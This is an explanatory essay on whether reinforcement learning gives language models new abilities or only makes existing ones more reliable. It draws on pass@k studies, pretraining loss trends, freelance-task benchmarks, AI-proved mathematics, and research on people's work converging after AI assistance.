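A language model can't easily start from nothing as AlphaGo Zero did. Random strings of words would almost never solve a maths problem, so there would be almost no successes to reward. Developers therefore apply reinforcement learning (RL) to a model that has already learned to predict text. In 2025 researchers began to argue about whether RL teaches the model anything new or only makes it use its existing abilities more often.

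Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by measuring pass@*k*, the share of problems a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems on 5% of attempts. After RL, it solves the first on 80% of attempts and never solves the second. RL has raised the average score on a single attempt from 5% to 40%, but with 128 attempts at each problem, the base model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model can solve only one.

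Yue and colleagues found that in mathematics, programming and questions about images, trained models did better than their base models with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one maths benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In a separate training run, the share of training problems solved on the first attempt rose from 26% to 43%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

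The base models might have guessed some answers correctly by luck. Answers in the AIME, an American maths competition used in the study, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. To check, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, and usually found at least one sound argument for each problem. They found the same pattern in programming, where a solution has to pass a set of tests and guessing hardly ever works.

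A 7-billion-parameter model trained on worked answers from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. In this comparison, imitation expanded what the small model could do, while RL did not. But the small model was imitating reasoning abilities that RL had helped bring out in DeepSeek-R1.

The many-attempts test is less informative about long tasks. Suppose a task has 100 steps and RL raises the chance of getting each step right from 90% to 99.9%. The model's chance of completing the task then rises from about 0.003% to 90%. The base model could already do every step, but it would need tens of thousands of attempts to complete the task once, and someone would have to recognise the successful one. For most purposes, the trained model has gained a new ability.

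Later studies also found gains that the test could detect. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model with RL for much longer than was usual at the time, and on a wider range of tasks. They reported in 2025 that the trained model could solve some problems that the starting model never solved, however many attempts it had. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that finds problems at the edge of a model's ability, gives the model guidance from a teacher on them, and then applies RL. The method improved results with both one attempt and 256, in models from three families. The teacher supplied some of the new ideas, so the improvement didn't come from RL alone.

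These results suggest that the pattern Yue and colleagues found depends on how developers use RL. A short run on familiar problems may mostly make a model more reliable, while a longer or better-guided one can add abilities. None of these experiments shows whether RL mainly improves reliability or adds abilities in the largest commercial models, which receive far more imitation training and RL.

### How much better prediction is worth

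In pretraining, a base model learns to predict text, and its loss measures how well it imitates its data before any RL. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026 by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), reports this loss for the company's models since GPT-3.5, measured on code from OpenAI's codebase that the company had kept out of training. Pachocki argues that the other methods developers use mostly make use of the intelligence that comes from learning to predict.

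The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the model that started to produce groundbreaking mathematics had a loss of about 0.76. The loss is logarithmic, so these differences are larger than they look. A loss of 0.91 means a typical probability of 40% for each correct token, and 0.76 means 47%. Over a hundred tokens, the model with the lower loss would be about three million times as likely as GPT-4 to write exactly what the programmer wrote.

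METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, analysed the figures for 13 of OpenAI's models. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and suggests that the loss fell faster because the company then applied two years of research and spare computing power at once. OpenAI's base models were therefore still getting better at imitation, and faster than before.

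Better imitation can't explain all of the progress, though. The loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and the shift to models that reason before answering. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the difference in scores came from RL.

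In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), calls loss an excellent research tool for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining, but notes that it does not depend on the RL stage. Loss is therefore useful for comparing base models but much less useful for comparing finished ones.

Two indexes that combine many tests show no faster improvement in ability from early 2026, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). We would expect ability to have sped up too if better prediction translated directly into it. Researchers at METR suggest that models also differ in how well they use a long stretch of output, for example to reason through a problem. A model that gets better at this can improve on tests without becoming much better at predicting text.

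The clearest earlier break in the indexes came around the time developers introduced reasoning models. Epoch AI, a research organisation, notes that developers began using more RL, more computing power per answer and written-out reasoning within a few months, so their effects are hard to separate. Progress did not accelerate on one set of programming tasks that allowed only five submissions and no external tools, perhaps because recent RL had not focused on such tasks.

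The blogger nostalgebraist observes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, and suggests that each company may have sped up when it began using reinforcement learning for reasoning on a large scale.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much progress in 19 open-weight reasoning models came from better prediction and how much from other sources. Among models with equal pretraining loss, scores on Epoch's index rose by about 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open-weight models overall. By this estimate, about half of the progress would have happened without any improvement in prediction, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%.

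The other half is only a rough measure of what imitation contributed. A company that builds a better base model may also be better at everything that comes afterwards, and some post-training is also imitation, often of other models. But the estimate is evidence against two extreme views, that RL adds little and that it has made pretraining unimportant. Ivanov also found that the result barely changed when he measured loss on web pages instead of code. This makes it less likely that the link between loss and ability exists only because newer models train on more code.

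### Real freelance projects

Test scores can exaggerate how much of people's work a system can do. The Remote Labor Index, which Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, uses 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields including game development, architecture, video and data analysis. Half of the projects had taken the freelancer more than about eleven hours. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good.

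The best agent in October 2025 succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, or about six. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, published in November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, which would be about 100 projects.

Agents' early successes were mostly in making images, editing audio, writing reports and programming interactive charts. Many of the failures were in work that combined several files or had to look right from every angle. They delivered videos that were far too short, 3D models of a house that changed between views, and floor plans that didn't match the client's sketches. Some files wouldn't open. Agents have improved a lot since then, but they still fail at more than half of the projects.

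One likely reason for the early failures is that records of this kind of work are incomplete. The internet contains many finished floor plans, but very few recordings of an architect noticing that a door opens into a bathtub and moving the door. A model trained on the finished plans therefore has few examples of the checking that went into them. RL can help if software can check whether the work is good, but that is harder for a floor plan than for a program, which can be run against tests.

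We also can't tell from the index how much of the improvement came from imitation. Between the two results, developers improved pretraining, RL and the software that lets agents use tools.

### Proofs that nobody had written

Research mathematics is a good test of the common argument that a system trained on human text can't go beyond what people already know. The proof of an open problem can't be in the training data, and a computer can often check whether a new proof is correct.

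djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. On 20 November 2026 the Riemann hypothesis joined the list, when Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, proved it with the company's internal Claude models.

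Among the 300 most-mentioned problems, counterexamples made up only a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. A much larger share might have suggested that the AI relied on searching for counterexamples, which can require more patience than insight. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes a similar share, 21%, in a single release by OpenAI that October. The release covered 372 problems, 63% of them fully solved.

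These results refute the claim that a model trained on human text can only repeat what people have written. They do not refute the weaker claim that such models succeed by combining known ideas in new ways. OpenAI's model proved a partial version of the Riemann hypothesis, and its paper describes the contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible. The mathematician Roman Sauer, quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), recognised a favourite trick of his own, and two papers that used it, in the model's solutions to two very different problems. He called the solutions "deeply creative".

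People often work this way too. Sauer mentions the common saying that mathematicians have only a few tricks, which they reuse again and again. Successful leaps in the MathWorks programming contests also often involve putting old code to a new use. If recombining known ideas counts as mere imitation, so does a large part of human mathematics. Some of the AI work is also not obviously recombination. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, writes of "clever new ideas" in the 372 papers, which mathematicians have yet to absorb.

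The model also failed on most of the about 4,000 problems OpenAI gave it, producing results on roughly one in eleven. Its successes don't test Byrnes's prediction about whole new sciences.

The proofs also don't show where the ability came from. The models had been trained on an enormous amount of human mathematics, then on problems where their answers could earn a reward, and some worked with human experts. In Go, DeepMind could test what happened without the human games. The nearest equivalent in mathematics would be the test suggested for Byrnes's 99% estimate, which gives the same RL to models trained on different amounts of human text. If the model trained on the least text eventually caught up, human text would look like a shortcut in mathematics too.

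### People who copy AI

People now also learn from the AI systems trained to imitate them. Hiromu Yakura and colleagues found that some words ChatGPT favours, such as "delve" and "meticulous", became more common in academic talks and podcasts after its release. Some speakers may have read from scripts that ChatGPT helped write, but the change also appeared in unscripted conversation.

Several experiments suggest that AI help makes people's work more alike. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024) asked about 300 people to write very short stories. Some writers could get up to five ideas from an AI, and readers rated their stories about 8% more novel than those of writers without AI. But the stories written with AI ideas were more similar to one another.

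Lennart Meincke, Gideon Nave and Christian Terwiesch (2025) found a similar effect when people brainstormed with ChatGPT. In one task, people had to invent a toy using a fan and a brick, and nine of those who used ChatGPT independently named theirs "Build-a-Breeze Castle".

Whether writing with a model makes people's essays more alike seems to depend on the model. Vishakh Padmakumar and He He (2024) had people write essays alone, with the base model GPT-3, or with InstructGPT, a post-trained version. Only InstructGPT made the essays significantly more alike. The sentences that people wrote themselves stayed as varied as before, so most of the loss of variety came from the text the model contributed. This fits the finding that post-training usually makes a model's output less varied.

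AI ideas can also add variety when people see them alongside other people's ideas. In an experiment by Joshua Ashkinaze and colleagues, more than 800 participants thought of new uses for everyday objects after seeing earlier suggestions. When many of those suggestions came from an AI, the group's ideas became more varied, though individual ideas were no more creative. The AI was an additional source of ideas here, whereas the essay writers let it write part of their text.

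Evidence from Go also points towards more novelty. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) analysed 5.8 million moves by professional players from 1950 to 2021. They used a superhuman Go program to estimate how good each move was, and checked when each game first departed from every earlier game in the record. After AlphaGo's victories, players made better decisions and played new moves more often, and those new moves were better than before.

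But a move can differ from past play and still become nearly every current player's choice. Before AlphaGo, professional Go players rarely invaded a corner at the 3-3 point early in the game, because they thought it gave the opponent too much influence elsewhere. AI programs did it often, and many professionals soon followed. A study that compares moves only with earlier games can detect that a move is new, but may miss it when players of the same generation start to play more alike.

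Go players can also use AI to test their own ideas, which the writers in these experiments could not. A program can estimate how each possible move changes the chance of winning, so a player can try an odd idea and find out whether it is any good. Someone who asks a chatbot for a story idea gets a suggestion, but no comparable test of the ideas she already had.
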